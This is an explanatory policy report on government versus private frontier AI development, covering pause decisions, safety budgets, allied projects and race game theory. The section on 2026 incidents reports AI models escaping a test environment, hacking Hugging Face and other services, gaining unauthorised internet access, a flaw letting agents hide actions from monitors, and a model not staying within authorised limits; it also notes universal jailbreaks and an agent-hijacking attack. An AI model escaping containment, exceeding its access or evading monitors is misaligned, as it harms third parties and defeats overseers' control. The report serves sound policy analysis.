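The other uncertain effect is on information security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, and more money and government help to defend them. But it would be a more tempting target, so serious attacks might come earlier, before its defences were ready. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect. Forethought concludes that the model weights would be harder to steal but that attackers would put more effort into stealing them. A merger is therefore more likely to keep the weights from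 ordinary criminals than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have an even stronger motive.

Forethought's tentative verdict that centralising is probably net bad rests on power concentration. Its researchers name several findings that could change their minds:

- The government can secure one project well enough but not several.
- Regulation does little to stop separate companies from racing.
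- China does not speed up as much as the United States, perhaps because it lacks chips, so a merger really does lengthen the American lead.
- Someone designs a project that would reliably share its technology and resist a coup.
- The danger of AI taking over, or of world-ending technologies spreading, outweighs the danger of concentrated power.
- A very good single project becomes achievable, or every achievable arrangement with several projects is bad.
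- Centralisation turns out to be inevitable, which would make the comparison pointless.

Different views about the relative size of the dangers probably explain much of the disagreement with Aschenbrenner's side. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks it is 50 per cent might accept much more concentrated power in exchange for a modest reduction in that risk. But they would also have to reject Forethought's view that a merger would hardly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Forethought bases that view mainly on its prediction that China would speed up.

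Forethought also thinks that the number of projects matters less than how well governments design or regulate them. If there is a single project, Forethought would like it to do only the basic training and safety testing, and to share models close to its best with private companies. If there are several, Forethought suggests that each should need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system.

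### The reply that competing companies are not safe

Forethought's preference for several developers depends on those developers being reasonably careful. Schneier and Sanders doubt that they can be. The founders of OpenAI, and later of Anthropic, feared what companies such as Google and Meta would do with AI and presented their own laboratories as more trustworthy. Schneier and Sanders argue that market incentives then turned both laboratories into huge companies that guard their investors' interests. If even people who founded companies for the sake of safety gave way to those incentives, finding better executives would not help much.

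Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts part of this, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. His company's strategy, a "race to the top", is to show that a careful developer can succeed and so push others to compete on safety. He says that rival companies usually became much more interested in a particular safety practice when job candidates told them it was the reason they had chosen Anthropic. This is the sort of competition Forethought hopes for, though the evidence comes from the head of the company that benefits.

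The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set this example, and that its racing encourages others to do the same. He thinks the benefit is not worth the extra speed because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

### Incidents and pauses in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. The change supports critics of competition, because it made Anthropic's caution depend on what its rivals were doing.

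In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had not been monitoring all the training and other work in which its models could use tools. After the intrusion, it cut off its frontier models' access to research systems where they could run code or reach the internet, then restored that access in stages.

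On 7 August OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model, might have "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its own written framework required. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI says the new security measures caused "great cost and delays", and estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

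These measures did not prevent another failure. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company's own test agents found more ways to escape, which it says it fixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review earlier in the year by the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had also found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

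OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal.

No new accident preceded Anthropic's main pause. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Smaller research runs continue and will make up some of the lost time.

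Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's training delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training starts. Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so it probably did postpone something. But Anthropic itself decides when its security is good enough to continue.

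Companies will sometimes stop even when it sets them back, and OpenAI followed its own rule when it slowed Astra. In June, the historian Ferguson (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that money and physical resources were the only constraints on the race between companies, but the later pauses show that this was too strong. Still, OpenAI's two training pauses were short and followed security failures, and the company decided for itself when to restart. Nobody has yet seen whether a company would stay stopped for many months while a rival overtook it.

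Staff can also put some pressure on their companies. According to an Axios column reprinted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), many people who work at OpenAI and Anthropic think it is no longer safe to release the strongest models their companies use internally. Researchers who are hard to replace can pressure their own executives, as well as a government, by threatening to leave, but automation would weaken that threat.

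The companies have had trouble acting together. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace on 12 September (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026), but a slowdown agreed between competitors might count as illegal collusion. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. Amodei wants Congress to let regulators block dangerous training or releases, and to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor.

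David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford the fixed costs and small ones could not. Amodei partly answers this objection by applying the rules only to frontier companies, but he leaves it to a regulator to decide which companies those are. By the end of November, eleven weeks after his first essay, Congress had passed no new law, and the September accord with the White House was voluntary. That is a short time for legislation. But Forethought would reconsider its preference for several projects under certain conditions, and one of them will look much closer to being met if Congress still fails to act.

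None of this shows how a government would have acted in the companies' place, because the United States had no state-run frontier project in 2026. Officials without investors to satisfy might have stopped for longer after July, or they might equally have carried on for fear of China and classified what happened. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and a secret project might have told far fewer. Government involvement does not prevent testing mistakes either. OpenAI describes an incident in cyber evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body. But the institute was testing a company's model, which is a much smaller job than building one and deciding when to stop.

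## The cases for funding only safety, for an allied project and for no race at all

A government has other options besides running a national AGI project or leaving frontier AI to companies. It can fund safety research without trying to build the most capable system, build that system with its allies, or negotiate with its rivals so that nobody builds it yet. People who favour these options want states to play a large part but think a national race would be dangerous or unnecessary.

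### Funding safety research

In *Accelerating AI* (2010), John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, urged the US government to support safe AI instead of restraining AI. He was answering people such as Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who wanted humanity to abandon research that might lead to uncontrollable machines. McGinnis thought no such ban could work. AI gives armies an advantage, so governments would not give it up alone. A treaty would be even harder to verify than nuclear disarmament, because a bomb requires heavy infrastructure, while he believed people could do AI research in a garage. He also objected to Joy's suggestion that scientists take a kind of Hippocratic oath, because many would refuse, governments would stop others from keeping it, and nobody can predict which discoveries will lead to dangerous AI.

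McGinnis wanted the government to fund "friendly AI", meaning AI that will not decide on its own to harm people. Officials do not know enough to write detailed requirements for such a system, or even to describe the finished product, so it would be hard to offer a prize for building one. He would instead copy the National Institutes of Health, which fund American medical research through grants. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose the projects. The programme would start small and cheap, and grow only if it worked.

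McGinnis's argument against bans is weaker now, because frontier models need huge data centres full of specialised chips. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in Persuasion in June 2026 that one Taiwanese company makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only one Dutch company builds. Governments could therefore monitor a ban. But Miotti also warns that better algorithms and hardware might make monitoring impossible within a few years, in which case McGinnis would be right.

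The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants both a ban and a research programme. Governments would cap the computing power that developers may use, to prevent them from building AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. The United States would also start an "Apollo project" for controllable, trustworthy AI. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre suggests that it could include:

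- security mechanisms built into AI chips, and the infrastructure to manage powerful computing with them
- formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a certain feature, such as an off-switch
- a national effort to make software verifiably secure, with AI tools rewriting existing programs
- investment in using AI for science, through the Department of Energy and the main science and health agencies.

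Aguirre prefers Apollo to the Manhattan Project as a model. According to Lawfare, each consumed about 0.4 per cent of US economic output a year, a share that would be $100 billion today. The Manhattan Project was a secret military effort to build one weapon, while Apollo was public and civilian, and its technologies had many uses. But Apollo was a race too, since President John F. Kennedy wanted Americans to reach the moon before the Soviets did. Aguirre thinks a Manhattan Project for AGI would hardly speed up AI, because companies already invest so much in it, and would mainly prompt China to start its own project, alarm Russia and make international agreements harder.

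*A+AI* (2024) proposes a safety programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, with many thousands of researchers, far more than any government now funds. But it concedes that nobody clearly knows what such a programme should do, whereas the Manhattan Project's scientists knew they had to build a bomb. It therefore recommends starting with a small team, including philosophers, to work out what is needed, and then growing fast. McGinnis wanted to start small for much the same reason. A government that suddenly put $100 billion into safety research would probably waste much of it.

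### Can safety research be separated from capability research?

To fund only safety, officials must be able to distinguish safety research from research that makes AI more capable. McGinnis did not try to separate the two, and the panels he proposed would choose projects that both advanced AI and had appropriate safeguards. He also wanted friendly AI to keep a head start in computing power so that it could help protect people from other kinds of AI. A rival state could reasonably see this as an attempt to get ahead.

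Some safety research, such as work on chip security, is easy to separate from work that makes models more capable. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, describes chips that would begin a large training run only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic keys. Such chips would not make any model smarter and might be slower or more expensive, so companies have little reason to develop them unless a government pays them or requires it.

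Reinforcement learning from human feedback cannot be separated in this way. People rate a model's answers, and developers then train the model to give answers that people rate highly. Aguirre calls it the dominant alignment technique and says that it works surprisingly well, though users can get round it with modest effort. It also helped to turn language models into popular products. OpenAI's researchers reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size without this training. A grant to improve the technique a few years earlier would have made models' answers safer and also sped up the AI race.

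One rough test is whether a company that cared only about profit would pay for the research. If it would, the work probably improves the product, and public money may add little. Chip locks and proofs that an off-switch works are more likely to need a public funder. But even this research could speed up the use of AI. Aguirre says that AI in weapons and command systems must be trustworthy and secure, which current AI is not. Generals who refuse to use an unreliable system might accept one with a proven off-switch. Aguirre's programme also includes investment in AI for science, so it is not purely about safety.

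Some Chinese researchers reject the goal of separating safety work from capability work. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University, proposes that safety and capability should advance in balance, like a 45-degree line on a graph with one on each axis. A government that followed this rule would fund both together, and outsiders would struggle to tell a safety programme from an ordinary AI programme.

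### Belfield's allied project

Belfield proposes developing frontier AI through a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership". The United States, allied democracies and Western companies would pool money, chips and energy to build enormous computing clusters and train frontier models, perhaps up to AGI. The allies could include Britain, EU countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia.

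Belfield thinks this sort of plan differs seriously from CERN, although many people call it a "CERN for AI". CERN does basic science with little military use, so rival states can take part. He thinks a joint project with China would be neither feasible nor desirable, because frontier AI matters so much to national security and is so tempting to steal. He prefers to compare the plan with the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with Lockheed Martin and several allies. Allies that contributed more money got more of the technology and earlier access to it. Belfield admits that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

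The partnership would begin with a pilot in which governments would order the next generation of chips in advance, build one cluster and train one frontier model. If that went well, they would pay for larger clusters and eventually bring in the remaining private and national projects. Chipmakers might sell their best AI chips only to the partnership for a time. The partnership could therefore become the West's only frontier developer, and Forethought's worries about a single project would then apply to it.

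Belfield ranks an allied project, a private project and a national project from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on seven criteria.

| Criterion | Meaning | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept the process as fair, and it spreads the benefits broadly | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Physical, staff and computer security keeps the system from people who might misuse it | 3 | 1 | 2 |
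| Safe | Nobody deploys the system until rigorous tests show that it is aligned and will not cause a catastrophe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | There is no harmful race that leads developers to take shortcuts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | The project is unlikely to cause instability or war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | Those in charge are unlikely to use AI to violate rights, concentrate power or erode democracy | 2 | 3 | 1 |
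| Feasible | The project has a good enough chance of happening | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A national project ranks first on security because one government can vet everyone strictly and control the buildings and networks. Companies cannot easily match this, and an allied project would have to trust more people.

But a closed project under one government would frighten other states. They might fear that this government would use AI to undermine their security and independence, and respond by racing or threatening force. Belfield therefore ranks national projects last on rivalry and peace. He also ranks them last on misuse, because one government would hold so much power and might use it against its own democracy.

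In his view, allies would make a surprise attack less likely because the United States would have to persuade them to support the plan without the enemy finding out. An allied project would also need to give its members information about training runs and risk assessments. It could show edited versions of this information to an adversary as reassurance.

These rankings are judgements. Belfield says that experts have reached no consensus and that he wants to contribute to the debate, not resolve it. The ranks also don't show how far apart the options are. They add up to 10 for the allied project and 16 for each of the other two, where lower is better, but these totals treat feasibility as just one criterion among seven. It should count for more, because the other advantages hardly matter if the project never happens. The rankings for peace and rivalry also both depend largely on the belief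 that adversaries would find an allied project less threatening. If that is wrong, the allied project could lose its advantage on both.

Some of the lower rankings are debatable too. Belfield writes that companies face strong pressure to race and lack sufficient protection against misuse, yet he ranks them above national projects on both counts. He may be right, since a race between states can lead to war and a government has an army and a police force. But someone who worries more about companies could reasonably reverse the order.

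### The drawbacks of sharing a project

Belfield acknowledges that joint decisions would be hard to make. If every member had to agree, one could block the whole project, and under majority voting the others could outvote the United States. He therefore expects the United States to make the final decisions after informing or consulting its partners, who could object or leave. The US government might also be unwilling to share the benefits of advanced AI with anyone.

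American control would make the project easier to start, but it would weaken the main argument for having allies. Belfield wants the computing clusters on American soil, with US agencies in charge of security. If the US government also decided when to train and deploy models, China might see little difference between the allied project and a national one. Allies would still have some influence if they could withhold something the United States needs, such as Dutch chipmaking machines or Taiwanese chips. They could also threaten to build a rival project together, but Belfield doubts this threat would be very credible, because the Asian allies depend on American military protection.

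Allies also have reason to doubt that they would get access to what they helped build. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project but had no say in its decisions, and after the war the United States denied them access to the bomb. In 2026, according to Miotti's article in Persuasion, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which forced the company to disable it. Allied governments would want firm guarantees that the United States could not cut off their access to a shared model.

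Each new partner in an allied project also gives spies another way in. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most damaging Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a German refugee with British citizenship. Belfield replies that several other atomic spies were American, and that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with its closest allies. Strict vetting would reduce the danger, but it would also slow research and put off some staff.

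Belfield ranks his own proposal last on feasibility. His case for it also depends on the assumption that progress will keep requiring far more computing power, until a single cluster costs hundreds of billions of dollars. If better algorithms made frontier models much cheaper, governments would have far less reason to pool their money.

### Why a race might defeat itself

Belfield hopes that the allies would have such a clear lead over China that they could be careful. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the United States should not race to superintelligence, with or without allies. They try to show that the assumptions Aschenbrenner and others use to justify a race also make it self-defeating.

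One assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Military power would have to increase suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. The winner would also need a way to overcome nuclear deterrence, or the loser could still threaten to retaliate. The other assumption is that states understand this and put their own survival first. If China did not understand it, the United States would have less reason to hurry.

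Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state would have to survive three dangers to win:

1. **War.** A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a strong motive to attack data centres or chip factories before the winner finished. It might use cyberattacks or limited strikes and hope to avoid nuclear retaliation.
2. **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's. The sudden leap that would make it decisive would leave researchers very little time to develop new ways of controlling it, and a race would leave even less.
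3. **Damage to democracy.** The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the army as over China. A secret, hurried project would give the public no chance to design limits on their power.

The United States might avoid war if China did not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would not need to race. The United States might try to hide its project, but huge data centres, heavy electricity use and the movements of well-known researchers would be hard to conceal. China might hold back from attacking if it expected to win the race, but the race would then have to be very close, leaving the United States no spare time for safety.

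Katzke and Futerman claim that the danger of losing control is greater if superintelligence is as powerful as supporters of a race believe, but they do not estimate how likely loss of control is. Their point about democracy applies directly to Aschenbrenner's hope that a democracy will win the race. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, asks how courts could enforce their rulings against the people who controlled a superintelligence.

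The argument does not work against people who want the United States to stay ahead but expect AI to bring steady economic growth and ordinary military improvements rather than a sudden decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. But people with these modest expectations also have little reason to demand an emergency project.

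### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race is avoidable, though even someone who accepts these dangers may think neither side can risk stopping. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which both sides would rather hold back together, but each would rather race than be the only one to hold back. The table uses their illustrative numbers, with the value of each outcome to the United States first and its value to China second.

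| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets nothing by holding back and 1 by racing. China faces the same payoffs. Both holding back and both racing are therefore stable outcomes (Nash equilibria), since neither country would gain by changing course alone. Both countries would much prefer to hold back together.

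In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does. The table would show a prisoner's dilemma if winning alone were worth 12 instead of 2. The United States would then race if China held back, because 12 is more than 10, and also if China raced, because 1 is more than 0. China would reason the same way, so each would get 1 instead of the 10 it would get if neither raced. The two games differ in whether a state would rather win alone than have nobody race.

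In a trust dilemma, a country can have good reason to hold back without being certain that the other will. Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. On average, the United States gets 10*p* by holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) by racing, so it should hold back if *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11 per cent. If restraint by both sides were worth only 3 rather than 10, *p* would have to be more than 50 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that monitoring of an agreement could be far from perfect, as long as a race would be very bad for everyone.

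Another of their examples is much less encouraging. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not, and considers that outcome just as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about survival will go ahead, because 10 per cent is less than 20. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. If the total danger of racing, including war and a coup, were 60 per cent, it would need to be only more than 40 per cent sure. An agreement with weak monitoring is therefore realistic only if leaders think that racing is very dangerous even for the winner.

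### Would a state rather win alone?

One objection is that winning alone may be worth much more than 2. A government might expect its superintelligence to obey it, enrich its citizens and permanently protect them from China. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the winner would take almost the whole market if its AGI were aligned, but that both sides would suffer if it were not.

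Some researchers at RAND, a research organisation that advises governments, also think a prisoner's dilemma is possible. Abraham, Kavner and Moon examine this possibility for the United States and China in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that cooperation would produce the most economic growth but that both countries would choose to sabotage each other. However, he begins by treating the contest as a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player always does better by not cooperating.

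Katzke and Futerman would reply that such a victory is mostly an illusion, because the winning country would also have to avoid a war, keep control of the system and stop the people who run it from taking over the state. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that supporters of a race see a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that they underestimate the dangers and may overestimate the prize. It adds that when one country races, its opponents are more likely to race too.

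This reply is convincing if leaders believe in the dangers and care about the whole country. A president who expected to control the system personally might not see the end of checks and balances as a loss. Leaders who trusted their own engineers might think the risk of losing control was close to zero. They would then see themselves as being in a prisoner's dilemma, even if they were badly mistaken. Supporters of restraint would therefore need to convince both governments that winning is dangerous before trying to negotiate an agreement.

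Even then, the two countries would need a way to check on each other. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because countries refuse inspections thorough enough to verify an agreement if inspectors could also learn their military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this rules out arms control for AI in general, because soldiers and civilians use similar systems everywhere. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because a project to build it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and no army or economy would depend on it yet.

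This answer's weakness is that a superintelligence project may look just like a successful AI business. Sam Altman has called OpenAI "a superintelligence research company", as Miotti notes, but the company also sells AI to the public. The same data centre could serve customers one month and train a far more capable model the next. Satellite images can show that the data centre exists but not what it is computing, so inspectors would need to check the chips or the training itself, which would again risk exposing secrets.

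A government that doubts an agreement is possible could still decline to race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow progress. Unlike a treaty, this would not require China's consent, but it would do little to stop anyone, including an American company, from building a superintelligence that nobody could control.

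## Whether government money produces more safety research

Most supporters of state backing expect public money to pay for safety work that companies neglect. Governments have funded such work for a few years, with encouraging results on a small scale. Public researchers, especially in Britain, have found weaknesses in frontier models that the developers then acknowledged. But these programmes cost very little compared with what companies spend on AI, and most of the new public money for AI in the United States is going to science, energy and defence.

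### What governments spend on safety

The British science and technology department budgeted £66 million for the AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years (DSIT, 2025). On 24 October 2026 the government announced an extra £120 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that this followed months of concern about security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. HM Treasury's announcement, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), does not specify when the money will be spent. If the institute spent it evenly over the three financial years to March 2030, its annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million.

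The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which funds alignment research. It began in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By 20 February 2026, when the first 60 projects received grants, the fund had grown to £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and the other funders include Microsoft, Anthropic, several charities and the governments of Canada and Australia.

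The closest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Congress gave it $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Half of a $10 million government loan brings its total this year to about $15 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

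| Programme | Budget | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million, then £60 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | 2025/26 to 2029/30 | Testing frontier models and studying their risks |
| Alignment Project (UK-led) | £27 million, partly private | First round, 2025–26 | Grants of up to £1 million for alignment research |
| Safeguarded AI, at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | £59 million | From 2024 | Mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave |
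| CAISI (US) | $10 million a year, and about $15 million in 2026 with the loan | Fiscal 2024 to 2026 | Voluntary model testing and technical standards |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, at the US National Science Foundation | $10.9 million in first awards, partly philanthropic | 2023 | University research on designing safe AI |
| AI Cyber Challenge, at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA | $29.5 million in prizes | 2023 to 2025 | AI tools that find and repair software flaws |
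| China AI Safety and Development Association | No known public figure | From 2025 | A network of Chinese institutions for research, testing and foreign exchanges |

These sums should not be added, because some programmes overlap. ARIA, for example, helps pay for the Alignment Project. DARPA's contest protects software from attackers and does little to keep AI itself under control. The Chinese total is especially hard to estimate, since public bodies such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory work on both safety and capability.

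All of these budgets are small compared with private investment. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for the year. The British institute's planned budget of £60 million, roughly $80 million, is about what those four companies expected to spend every hour.

Most of that private money goes to data centres and equipment, so it would be fairer to compare public safety budgets with companies' safety budgets. But the leading developers do not publish theirs, and safety spending is hard to define. OpenAI, for example, would have to decide whether to count the extra computing power it uses to monitor its models. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Fortune reported the following year, citing unnamed sources, that the team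 never received anything close to that. If the four companies spent a tenth of one per cent of their planned capital budgets on safety, that would be about nine times the institute's yearly budget.

Public grants matter more to researchers outside AI companies. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* called even the original £15 million a meaningful addition to the field and compared it with grants from Open Philanthropy, then the largest charitable funder of this research.

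### What the money has bought

In 2025 CAISI's staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent could take over a session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI reported that September that the attack succeeded about 50 per cent of the time and that it had fixed the flaws within one business day. Because OpenAI had already released the product, a private security researcher would quite possibly have found the flaws without CAISI, though a criminal might have found them first.

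The British institute has measured how hard it is to break different companies' safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 states that its experts found a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests, in every system they tested. But the time they needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart.

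A developer could run such a test on its own model, but it could not easily test a rival's safeguards before release, and it would have a reason to publish only flattering results. A private evaluator could compare safeguards if several companies gave it access. METR and Redwood Research, which are not government bodies, found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in 2026, so public funding is not the only way to pay for independent tests. Its main advantages are probably that evaluators do not depend on developers for their income and can work with government experts on cyberattacks and weapons.

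The best available evidence that more money produces more findings is a weak comparison between the two institutes. When developers release a frontier model, they often publish a system card, a document describing its tests and risks. Transformer reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed multiple vulnerabilities found by the British institute, which is better funded, and none found by CAISI. Supporters of public funding would expect this result, but the institutes also differ in their access and political support, and CAISI may have found problems that the companies did not mention.

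The Alignment Project's grants are too recent to judge by results, but they do cover work that companies might not pay for. AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the 60 projects:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The researchers train the checker to have as little agency, or drive to act, as possible.
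- Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules, incentives and limits on an AI system's memory could shape its behaviour.
- Physicists at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict, and which might help developers steer models towards safer behaviour.

A company could also have used the Stanford method to train better models, and the researchers plan to test whether a related change speeds up training. A company would find it much harder to turn the economists' work into a product.

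Research can also succeed without changing what a government does. CAISI appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before the Trump administration imposed export controls on that model in 2026, but Transformer reports that the tests seem to have had little influence on the decision. Neither institute can order a developer to fix a problem.

### The Genesis Mission

The United States has put far more money into the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. President Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025 (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025) and compared it with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. He told the Department of Energy to build a platform combining the government's scientific data with its supercomputers. Researchers would use it to train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses and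 direct experiments in robotic laboratories.

The department had 60 days to propose at least 20 national challenges in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy, critical materials and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them. Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that the administration later added the goal of doubling the productivity of American research within a decade.

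The Genesis Mission order came without a budget. The Department of Energy announced $320 million of related investments in December 2025 and then offered $293 million for research teams, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*. In July 2026 it selected nearly 300 projects in energy, discovery science and national security, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that by November around 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had promised another $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and similar support.

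Congress has been willing to spend less than the White House wanted. Both chambers rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office to set up AI supercomputers. In November a Senate committee proposed spending no more than about $467.8 million on Genesis work at the department. Darío Gil, who leads the programme, told FedScoop that it was "limited by funding".

Very little of this appears to be safety work. In the order, Trump required cybersecurity, careful vetting of users and protection for classified data, which should make the platform harder to attack or steal from. But he did not ask anyone to research how to keep advanced AI under human control. MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* describes challenges on chronic disease, the electricity grid, infrastructure and chipmaking. In another challenge, the Department of War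 and the nuclear weapons agency will use AI to speed up the design, testing and certification of weapons components. The programme's purpose is to make AI do more, but some of its nearly 300 projects may produce better ways to check an AI system's answers as a useful by-product, since a physicist cannot rely on a model that invents results.

### How much computing power a national project could gather

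A government-led project of the kind Aschenbrenner wants would be much larger than the Genesis Mission. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) of Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated that the United States could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> computing operations by the end of 2027. This would be about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's training run and 500 times the largest run when they wrote.

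They based the budget on two earlier national projects. At its peak the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of US economic output, equal to about $122 billion a year in 2025. NASA's budget reached about 0.8 per cent at the peak of the Apollo programme, or $244 billion. (Lawfare's lower figure for Apollo is probably an average over the whole programme.)

Berg and Ho then worked out what the larger sum could buy:

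1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 per cent of it going on hardware.
2. Each dollar initially buys enough chips for 22 billion operations per second, and this improves by 30 per cent a year.
3. The project trains one model for 100 days. It uses 40 per cent of the chips' theoretical capacity and doubles their speed with less precise arithmetic.

The result is about 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations. A separate calculation from Nvidia's expected sales gave the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips, enough for about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations. Those chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could supply this from gas plants already due in 2027, and could use the Defense Production Act to prioritize the project's orders.

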